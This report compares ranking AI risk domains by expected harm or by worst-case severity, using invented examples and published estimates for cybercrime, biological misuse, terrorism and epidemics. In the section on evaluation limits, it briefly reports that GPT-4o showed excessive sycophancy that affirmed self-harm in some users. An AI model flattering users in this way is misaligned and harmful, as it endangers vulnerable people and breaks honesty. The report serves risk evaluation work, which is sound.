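# Ranking AI risk domains by expected harm or by worst case

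## What is being ranked, and how the two rules differ

A risk domain is a kind of harm that AI systems may cause or enable and that evaluators assess as a unit, such as cyberattack, biological weapons, fraud, or loss of human control over the system. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups cannot test AI systems equally thoroughly for every kind of harm, so they rank the domains and start near the top.

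AI risk domains can be ranked by expected harm, which is damage weighted by its probability, or by the size of the worst plausible outcome. The two rules can produce different rankings from the same facts.

### Risk domains and what it takes to assess one

No single list of domains exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes a consensus forming around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, where a system acts against human intentions or rapidly improves itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has AI self-improvement in place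 of loss of control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 domains, including false information, unemployment and environmental harm.

The boundaries between domains affect both rankings, and they are not always clear. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system helping someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Splitting a domain in two divides its expected harm between the halves, so each half ranks lower on expected harm than the whole did. But the half containing the worst event keeps the original worst-case score, so it can hold the same place in the worst-case ranking.

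Assessing a domain usually begins with threat modelling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity. Analysts work out who might do what with an AI system and how that would lead to severe harm. They can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask what AI would contribute to it, or they can start from what a model can do and project forward. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, with help from forecasting studies, expert workshops and tabletop exercises. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), threat modelling should produce a realistic description of the most plausible pathways to harm and their expected damages.

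Evaluators use those pathways to decide which capabilities to measure, then build tests for them and set a score above which misuse becomes possible. For biological and chemical risks, for instance, one threshold OpenAI set is whether a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A test for that is little use for measuring whether a model can break into a hardened computer network, which requires different experts and a different threshold.

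Evaluating a model takes time and money. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with a short window manage basic prompting and some red-teaming (deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses), and they get shallow results in which they have little confidence. A longer window gives better results but takes more expert hours and may delay the model's release. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the cost of running one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in the thousands of dollars for some models. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it is a real obstacle for a university group that wants to run several benchmarks on many models.

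Expert labour looks like the harder limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the best-known independent evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes, lack the resources to keep pace with frontier development. Evaluators therefore rank risks, and the US standards agency NIST, as Saeri and colleagues report, tells organisations that they must triage because resources are finite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists ranking risks to guide the use of resources among the ordinary uses of risk management in product safety.

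### Expected harm and worst-case severity

Both rules start from a harm distribution, which gives the possible amounts of harm from a domain in a given period and the probability of each. For example, a hypothetical domain might have a 90% chance of causing no deaths in the coming year, a 9% chance of causing 100 deaths and a 1% chance of causing 10,000.

Expected harm is the sum of all the possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability:

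$$E = p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + \dots + p_n h_n$$

Here each *h* is an amount of harm and each *p* is its probability. For the invented domain, the sum is 0 + 9 + 100, or 109 deaths a year. The outcome with a 1% chance accounts for 100 of those deaths. A distribution in which rare, very large events make up much of the total has a heavy tail, and its expected harm is hard to estimate.

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but using the word "risk" for them is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this meaning to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential analysis of nuclear accidents. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, fits this tradition. According to the summary in Saeri and colleagues, it advises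 organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

Worst-case severity is the size of the worst outcome that evaluators judge plausible. Without the plausibility condition, every domain would tie, because with enough imagination even a wave of AI-assisted fraud could lead to a banking collapse, then a war, then human extinction. Evaluators therefore need a threshold for plausibility, and setting it requires a judgement about probability. The worst-case rule uses probability only to decide which outcomes to consider, then ignores how likely each one is. In the invented domain above, a threshold of 1% gives a worst case of 10,000 deaths, and a threshold of 5% gives a worst case of 100 deaths.

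In practice, AI developers describe the bar in words. OpenAI requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum asks for a "credible pathway" and adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, while warning developers against becoming overly speculative. Neither gives a number for how likely the harm must be, so two careful teams could apply the same test to the same scenario and reach different conclusions.

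### Three domains, two orders

The following invented figures show how differently the two rules can rank the same domains. In Domain A, about 500 people die each year in separate incidents. Domain B has a 5% chance each year of an event that kills 2,000 people. Domain C has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million.

| Domain | Expected deaths a year | Worst case in a year | Place by expected harm | Place by worst case |
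|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | about 500 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 5% × 2,000 = 100 | 2,000 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200 | 10,000,000 | 2 | 1 |

The order is A, C, B by expected harm and C, B, A by worst case. Domain A moves from first to last, even though both rankings use the same facts and neither contains a mistake.

The expected figures are long-run averages, which can differ from what happens in a single decade. Over ten years, Domain A would almost certainly kill about 5,000 people, and Domain B would have a 40% chance of producing at least one of its disasters. Domain C averages 200 deaths a year, but it would almost surely cause none in that decade, because the chance of its event occurring is about 1 in 5,000.

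C would rank first under both rules if its probability were above 1 in 20,000, because its expected harm (the probability multiplied by 10 million) would then exceed A's 500. That threshold is only 2.5 times the assumed probability of 1 in 50,000. At 1 in 100,000, C would tie with B, and below that it would rank last by expected harm, so a fivefold range of probabilities separates last place from first.

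The worst-case order also depends on C's probability, but only on whether it meets the plausibility bar. With the bar at 1 in 100,000 a year, C ranks first. Raising the bar to 1 in 10,000 excludes C's only event, so B ranks first, A ranks second, and C has no harm left to rank. As C's probability rises, its expected harm grows smoothly, while its worst case jumps from nothing to 10 million at the bar and stays there.

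### The case for each rule

The best argument for expected harm is that it counts each death the same, whether the victim dies alone or among millions. Suppose a year of testing effort could remove a tenth of the harm from any one of the three domains. It would prevent 50 expected deaths a year if spent on A, but only 20 if spent on C. Evaluators who started with C because its worst case is the most frightening would therefore prevent 30 fewer expected deaths a year. Expected harm also reflects the whole distribution of outcomes and responds to evidence. If researchers learn that C is half as likely as they thought, its expected harm halves, while its worst-case score doesn't change.

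That calculation assumes that effort works equally well in every domain, which is rarely true. Both rules measure the size of a problem but not how much of it testing could remove. Evaluators may learn little from another round of tests, even in a domain with large expected harm.

The case for the worst-case rule starts from the view that a large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread out. Strict weighting by probability ignores this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who values deaths equally and maximises expected utility must choose the risk to the fifty. Choosing the risk to one person instead, to avoid the larger disaster, seems a morally reasonable form of caution, but strict weighting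 forbids it. Someone can be cautious in this way without being pessimistic, ranking Domain C first while still putting the chance of its event at 1 in 50,000.

Domain A also produces cases to study every year, which can help improve its safeguards, while C gives no such feedback. The Frontier Model Forum includes this among its reasons for treating extreme risks separately. It says the harm may be immediate or irreversible and typically comes without adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react. If people can learn from A's failures but must prevent C's in advance, that is a reason to look at C early, even if doing so means somewhat more expected deaths.

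The last argument for the worst-case rule is that it needs less precise estimates. C's place by expected harm depends on telling 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 20,000, and for AI nobody can do that from a track record. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that existing figures often rest on expert consultation instead of historical data. The worst-case rule only requires evaluators to judge whether C is above the bar. That is easier but can still be difficult, because an evaluator who cannot tell 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 20,000 may not be able to say whether C clears a bar at 1 in 30,000 either.

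AI companies use both rules, though not always explicitly. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it prioritises tests for biological threats over tests for chemical ones because biological threats have higher potential severity, which is worst-case ranking. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", which leaves out likelihood, but the framework also refers to domains where severe risks "may be most likely to arise". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 10% for its prioritisation of severe and probable risks, because it expresses a general preference for high-risk domains without listing the scenarios considered or justifying the choice in detail. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which rule produced its list of domains, or whether any rule did. This report discusses compromises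 between the two rules later.

### A guide to where to look first

A domain's high rank is a reason to test for that kind of harm sooner or more thoroughly, but it does not measure how dangerous a particular model is. A strong model may be more dangerous in a low-ranked domain than a weak model is in the top-ranked one. In its framework, OpenAI separates choosing which domains to prioritize from assessing what a model can do, under the headings "Deciding where to focus" and "Measuring capabilities".

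In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has critical capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Cybersecurity had been on the company's short list of tracked domains since at least April 2025, which is why it was testing for these capabilities, but the warning about Astra came from a few days of evaluations and from expert assessments.

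*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. In its example, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

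## Estimating the harm from each domain

To rank domains by expected harm, evaluators need to estimate how much harm AI adds to each one, rather than the domain's total harm, because tests of AI systems can only help prevent the added harm. For example, criminals stole money online long before chatbots existed, and most of that theft would continue without chatbots.

### Total harm and added harm

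Added harm is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, which analysts call the baseline:

$$E_{\text{added}} = E_{\text{with AI}} - E_{\text{baseline}}$$

A 2% rise in a harm that costs $500 billion a year adds $10 billion. A harm that costs $2 billion a year would have to grow to six times its size to add as much. AI can also reduce a harm, since it may help defenders more than attackers.

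Analysts estimate harm from records of past events, from models that multiply the steps leading to harm, and from forecasts. Records are the best evidence for harms that happen often, and they usually supply the baseline. They rarely show AI's share, because victims seldom know whether a thief used AI. They also leave out events that haven't happened yet, such as a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid, which would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, according to a July 2026 report listed under the *Threat Modeling* research of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. How far future events may exceed past ones depends on the tail exponent, which describes how fast the probability of an event falls as its size increases.

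A causal-chain model can directly estimate the harm that AI adds. Suppose 100 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million. If AI let each criminal attempt 12 attacks with a 6% success rate, the damage would be $72 million, so AI would have added $22 million. But errors multiply too, so an analyst who sets all four numbers at twice their true values gets an answer 16 times too high. The estimate also leaves out any route to harm that the analyst overlooks.

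Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment, and the nuclear industry has used it for decades. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* argues for applying it to AI. A few weeks of testing can't reveal harms that have no precedent, while this kind of model requires assessors to write down their assumptions and account for safeguards that fail. The paper also acknowledges that probabilities for novel events are subjective, that AI may change faster than assessors can work, and that a thorough assessment takes more time and expertise than a small organisation may have.

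Forecasts can cover events that have never happened. Researchers ask specialists or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely an event is. But waiting a year or two won't show whether a probability of 1 in 300 was right, and the two groups can disagree widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a hundredfold difference between their estimates for human extinction from engineered pathogens. Forecasters also supply many of the numbers in causal-chain models, so agreement between a model and a forecast is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

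### The cost of cybercrime

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compared 27 estimates, most of which they derived from other people's data. Their own new estimate, built from the sources they trusted most, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

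Of the total of about $500 billion, individuals lose about $200 billion directly, much of it to fraud. Businesses and public bodies lose or spend another $200 billion when attacks succeed, and extra spending on defence accounts for the remaining $100 billion. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security, which are harder to measure.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 companies, in which 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had a bad outcome such as stolen money. The worst incident cost the affected companies £8,260 on average, which is about $726 per company when averaged over the whole sample. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover other incidents, by 1.4 million companies, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from Britain to the world. The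 result is roughly $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

They describe the factor of 3 as a subjective judgement. Companies that had any breach averaged about 20 a year, so treating every breach as equally costly would make the figure almost seven times larger. Counting only the worst breach would cut the original figure by two-thirds.

The figure for individuals is just as sensitive. It comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that covered six types of cybercrime. Those types made up about 30% of complaints by individuals in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. Using the 2019 share gives worldwide losses of about $210 billion, and using the 2024 share would give about $440 billion.

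Estimates of cybercrime losses also depend on the share that victims are assumed to report. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of their losses and about $70 billion if they report 90%. Definitions vary too, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors gain publicity from large numbers. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by the research company Cybersecurity Ventures, about 20 times the GovAI figure.

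Some of the largest figures do not estimate expected harm. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, and the second counts every asset as exposed, including cornfields. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three totals as theoretical maximums. Using the $22.5 trillion in a ranking by expected harm would therefore mix a worst-case figure with estimates of expected harm.

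The $500 billion is a total, and Lukosiute and colleagues do not estimate how much AI adds to it. They calculate that a 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion and a 0.2% rise $1 billion. Nobody could detect even the 20% rise by watching the total, because the 90% range is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking narrower signs instead, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people working in fraud operations.

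### What AI adds to cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built causal-chain models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from a success. They first estimated these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, then re-estimated them for attackers with an AI system able to solve certain tasks from two standard hacking tests. They repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible totals for yearly damage.

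In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised expected damage, most of all for phishing. It fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of the method. To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut out some of the rare, expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

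Nine human experts also made estimates for one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. But one human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are some evidence that AI adds to cyber risk, but don't establish how much.

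Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study one narrow kind of attack, worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful attack code such worms need, and that anyone can download the AI model without safeguards. Under those conditions, they estimate that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year.

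Their baseline shows how much the choice of evidence matters:

- **Past record:** Two worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, both in 2017. Averaged over the period, that is on the order of $1 billion a year.
- **Forecasts of one large attack:** The experts' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 implies $2.4 billion a year. The superforecasters' median implies about $1 billion.
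- **Forecasts of total damage:** When Halstead and Righetti asked for the probabilities of different amounts of total damage, the median expected damage was about $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters.

Small probabilities of extreme losses explain some of this gap. Both groups gave roughly a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds about $1 billion a year or more to expected damage, as much as the historical average. Halstead and Righetti find the highest baselines implausible and give them less weight. The forecasts were more consistent about AI's proportional effect, with the risk multiplied by about three to five.

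The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and it closed before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing attack code than its predecessors. Respondents typically expected AI to reach the assumed capability around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos-level model without safeguards would already have that capability. The added $1 billion to $10 billion would follow only if someone released such a model.

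### Biological misuse

Biological attacks have been very rare, so estimates of harm in this domain rely on forecasts and models. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

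The survey also covered safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. The median forecast for that scenario was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The survey summary does not include a forecast with these safeguards for the 1.5% scenario.

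These probabilities imply a minimum death toll. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people:

$$(0.015 - 0.003) \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200 \text{ added deaths a year}$$

With AI, there would be at least 1,500 deaths a year, including the baseline of 300. In the other scenario, AI adds at least 950 deaths a year without the safeguards and at least 100 with them, so the safeguards prevent almost 90% of the added deaths.

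The assumed size of the epidemic matters even more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million, the same 1.2 percentage points would mean 30,000 added deaths a year, 25 times the minimum.

Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave attackers substantial help and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths without that help and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar or somewhat lower estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000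 to 8,000.

Righetti's central death figures, 2,000 and 14,000, are medians from repeated random draws. They probably underestimate expected harm, which is an average, because a few very bad outcomes raise the average of such a distribution above its median. Multiplying 0.15% and 1.0% by 2.5 million gives higher figures, 3,750 and 25,000.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare forecasts with the results of a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. After they learned the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

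The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since, so it is poor evidence about what AI can do now. But the survey done alongside it does weaken the earlier forecasts. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, which was the condition for the 1.5% forecast. Yet the forecasters in the trial study, surveyed later that year, gave only 0.3% before they saw the results, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They were a different group, but their lower forecast makes the fivefold rise in the first survey look less reliable. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose only to 0.7%.

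They also disagreed widely. Before the results, a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. At the minimum toll, those two probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, counting all deaths and not just AI's share. Disagreement about probability therefore changes the estimate even more than the size of the epidemic does.

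### Comparing the two domains

Comparing financial losses with deaths requires putting a dollar value on each death. Righetti treats 12,000 added deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death, and the table uses that rate.

| Source | Assumption about AI | Added harm a year | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | Many more hackers can build worms, no safeguards | $1–10 billion | $1–10 billion |
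| Lukosiute and colleagues | Cybercrime rises by 2% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues | Cybercrime rises by 20% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists | At least 1,200 deaths | At least $10 billion |
| Righetti, reviewers' medians | Substantial help for attackers, no added safeguards | 6,000 deaths | $50 billion |
| Righetti | Substantial help for attackers, no added safeguards | 12,000 deaths | $100 billion |

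On the central estimates, cybercrime clearly ranks above biological risk by total harm. Its estimated harm of $500 billion a year is about 30 times the dollar value of the 2,000 deaths in Righetti's baseline for biological risk. The two would be similar only if cybercrime were near the bottom of its range and biological risk near the top.

Either cybercrime or biological misuse could rank first by added harm. AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to match Righetti's central estimate for biological misuse, but by only 2% to match the minimum from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Nobody has measured the actual change, which could be a decrease if AI helps defenders more than criminals. The percentage needed also depends on how much cybercrime already costs. Adding $100 billion would take a 10% rise if it costs $1 trillion a year, but a doubling if it costs $100 billion.

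The uncertainty about biological misuse is wider still. Righetti's estimates of deaths with AI range in value from about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion, a factor of roughly 250. Changing the dollar value assigned to a death can also reverse the ranking of the two domains. Saeri and colleagues use a severity scale that puts a million deaths in the same category as $100 billion in losses. This would imply only $100,000 per death, though they acknowledge that the two may not be equivalent. At that value, Righetti's 12,000 deaths would count as $1.2 billion, and a rise in cybercrime of about a quarter of 1% would outweigh them.

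The estimates are also not fully independent, because Luca Righetti is an author of the cybercrime estimate, the worm study, the 2025 biorisk survey and the bioterrorism model. Ranking either domain first by added expected harm depends mainly on assumptions about how much AI helps attackers and how many people an epidemic would kill.

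## When a few extreme events make up most of the expected harm

In the estimates for biological misuse, a few very deadly outcomes raise the average far above the median. If the same is true of other domains, the choice between the two ranking rules might hardly matter. Rare disasters would make up most of the expected harm, so the domain with the worst plausible disaster would usually have the highest expected harm too.

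That argument works for only some kinds of harm, depending on the tail exponent, how often events happen and how large they can get.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Let *m* be the smallest event that analysts count and *a* the tail exponent. The probability that an event is larger than *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a$$

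The survival function gives the probability that an event exceeds a given size. At *a* = 1, that probability falls by a factor of ten each time the size grows tenfold. At *a* = 2, it falls by a factor of a hundred.

The average size of an event is *m* plus the area under the survival function beyond *m*:

$$E[X] = m + \int_m^\infty \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a dx = \frac{a\,m}{a-1}$$

The integral is finite only if *a* is above 1. At *a* = 1, events that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people add as much to the average as events that kill 100 to 1,000. Each later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If *a* is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

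When the average is finite, the share of it that comes from events larger than some size *t* follows in two steps. Such an event has probability (*m*/*t*)^*a*, and its average size is *at*/(*a* − 1), because the upper part of a Pareto distribution is another Pareto distribution with *t* as its minimum. Multiplying the two and dividing by the overall average leaves

$$\text{share from events larger than } t = \left(\frac{m}{t}\right)^{a-1}$$

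Events more than 1,000 times the minimum make up about 50% of the expected harm at *a* = 1.1, 3% at *a* = 1.5 and 0.006% at *a* = 2.4. The difference between 1.1 and 1.5 is easy to miss in a small dataset, even though it reduces the share from about half to 3%.

### Capping the death toll

No event can kill more people than are alive, so expected deaths are finite. Suppose *a* = 0.7, the smallest event kills 1,000 people, and the largest possible event kills 8 billion. Events then kill about 270,000 people on average, while the median event kills about 2,700.

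Fewer than 1% of these events kill more than a million people, but they account for 94% of expected deaths. Events that kill more than a billion account for almost half, although only about 1 event in 21,000 is that large. A historical record of 72 events would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including one that large. Averaging the record would therefore almost certainly underestimate expected harm.

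The cap makes the average finite, but it is also one of the main things that determine the average. Lowering the cap from 8 billion to 800 million halves the average, to about 135,000. The average also depends on how the analyst treats outcomes above the cap. The figure of 270,000 comes from removing those outcomes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If every outcome above the cap instead counts as the death of all 8 billion people, the average rises to about 390,000, and extinction accounts for almost a third of it.

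### Terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of attacks since 1968, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. The paper fits a power law to the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, using maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The fitted exponent is 2.38.

That exponent describes the probability density, the curve for events of exactly a given size, which falls one power faster than the survival function. The tail exponent *a* is therefore about 1.4, and attacks over 1,000 times the minimum size make up about 6% of expected deaths. Putting 2.4 into the share formula by mistake would give 0.006%.

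Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found that the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, was not a statistical fluke under any of the four models they fitted. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed that one, which left a largest attack of about 500 deaths. Then they drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining data, fitted a curve to the tail of each, and used it to calculate the probability of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. The probability was about 30% with a power law, or 35% when they also let the start of the tail vary. It was 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a log-normal, both of which eventually fall faster than any power law.

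The 2007 paper rejected the log-normal, but the later analysis compared the models only in the tail, where the data could not show which fit better. The spread between 11% and 35% therefore reflects uncertainty that more careful calculation won't remove.

With a tail exponent of 1.4 and a minimum of 10 deaths, attacks at least as deadly as the one on New York make up about 11% of expected deaths from attacks in the tail. Attacks that kill between 10 and 100 people make up about 60%. Although terrorism has a heavy tail, an evaluator who looked only at the worst case would miss most of the expected deaths.

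The result is different for attacks in which the attacker and the target came from different countries. These made up 12% of the database, and their density exponent was 1.93, so *a* is about 0.93 and their average harm would be infinite without a cap. An evaluator who made international terrorism a separate domain would find that extreme events make up most of its expected harm, while one who kept all terrorism together would not.

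### Epidemics

Epidemics have a much heavier tail. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS account for about 82% of all the deaths.

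Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models only the largest observations. Because a death toll can't exceed the world's population, then 7.7 billion, they replaced each toll with a value that is almost identical in the historical range but rises to infinity as the toll approaches that cap. They fitted a tail to the transformed values above 200,000 deaths, which gave *a* of about 0.62, and converted the result back into real deaths. The average for the whole distribution came to 7 million deaths instead of 4.9 million, because it included disasters that could happen but haven't.

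Their estimate of the exponent *a* is uncertain. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.4 to 1.7, and they concede that more data could make the uncapped average finite. But the estimate stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and when, in separate trials, they dropped between one and seven epidemics.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and was not convinced. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average even without a cap, fitted all 72 epidemics well. He also simulated death tolls from the log-normal, and Cirillo and Taleb's tests for a power law did not distinguish them from the real ones. His *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) finds that a power law describes the data adequately only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.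 The fitted exponent also rises as the minimum death toll for inclusion rises, as it would if the data were log-normal.

Corral also criticizes the record, which contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Dropping epidemics at random tests how much the result depends on particular entries, but it can't make up for epidemics that nobody recorded.

The choice between a power law and a log-normal matters less for ranking risk domains than one might expect from the dispute, because extreme events account for most of the expected deaths under both. With Corral's fitted values, and excluding death tolls above 8 billion, the log-normal gives an average of more than 11 million deaths per epidemic, about 99% of which come from epidemics that kill over a million people.

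Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a different measure, deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and had full figures for 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 so that modern vaccines and treatments wouldn't affect the results. Their maximum-likelihood fit gave *a* of about 0.71, which changed little when they altered the historical figures by up to 50%. They also found that the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold, so a constant event rate is a poor assumption even when the shape of the tail holds steady. The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so the corrected version is the one to use for the yearly probabilities of particular epidemics.

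More recent outbreaks look slightly less extreme. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) covers outbreaks from 1960 to 2015 and reports an exponent of 1.05 (standard error 0.08) for those with more than 300 deaths. With that margin of error, the true exponent could be above or below 1. The dataset also leaves out pandemics, the events that matter most here, or counts only their deaths within one country.

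### Average deaths from pandemics in a year

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulate 100,000 versions of the coming year instead of fitting a curve to a short record. They model how diseases jump from animals to people, how they spread along travel routes and how public health systems respond. The average across these simulations is 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, plus 26,000 from viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

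Most of that average must come from pandemics worse than COVID-19. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that deadly at 2–3%, and they estimate that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021. If no pandemic were ever worse, pandemics of that size would add at most about 360,000 deaths a year to the average. Smaller outbreaks don't kill the roughly two million people a year needed to make up the rest. The online analysis *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* finds a similar pattern in historical data, with 94% of expected epidemic deaths, measured as a share of the population, coming from years in which epidemics kill at least 0.1% of humanity.

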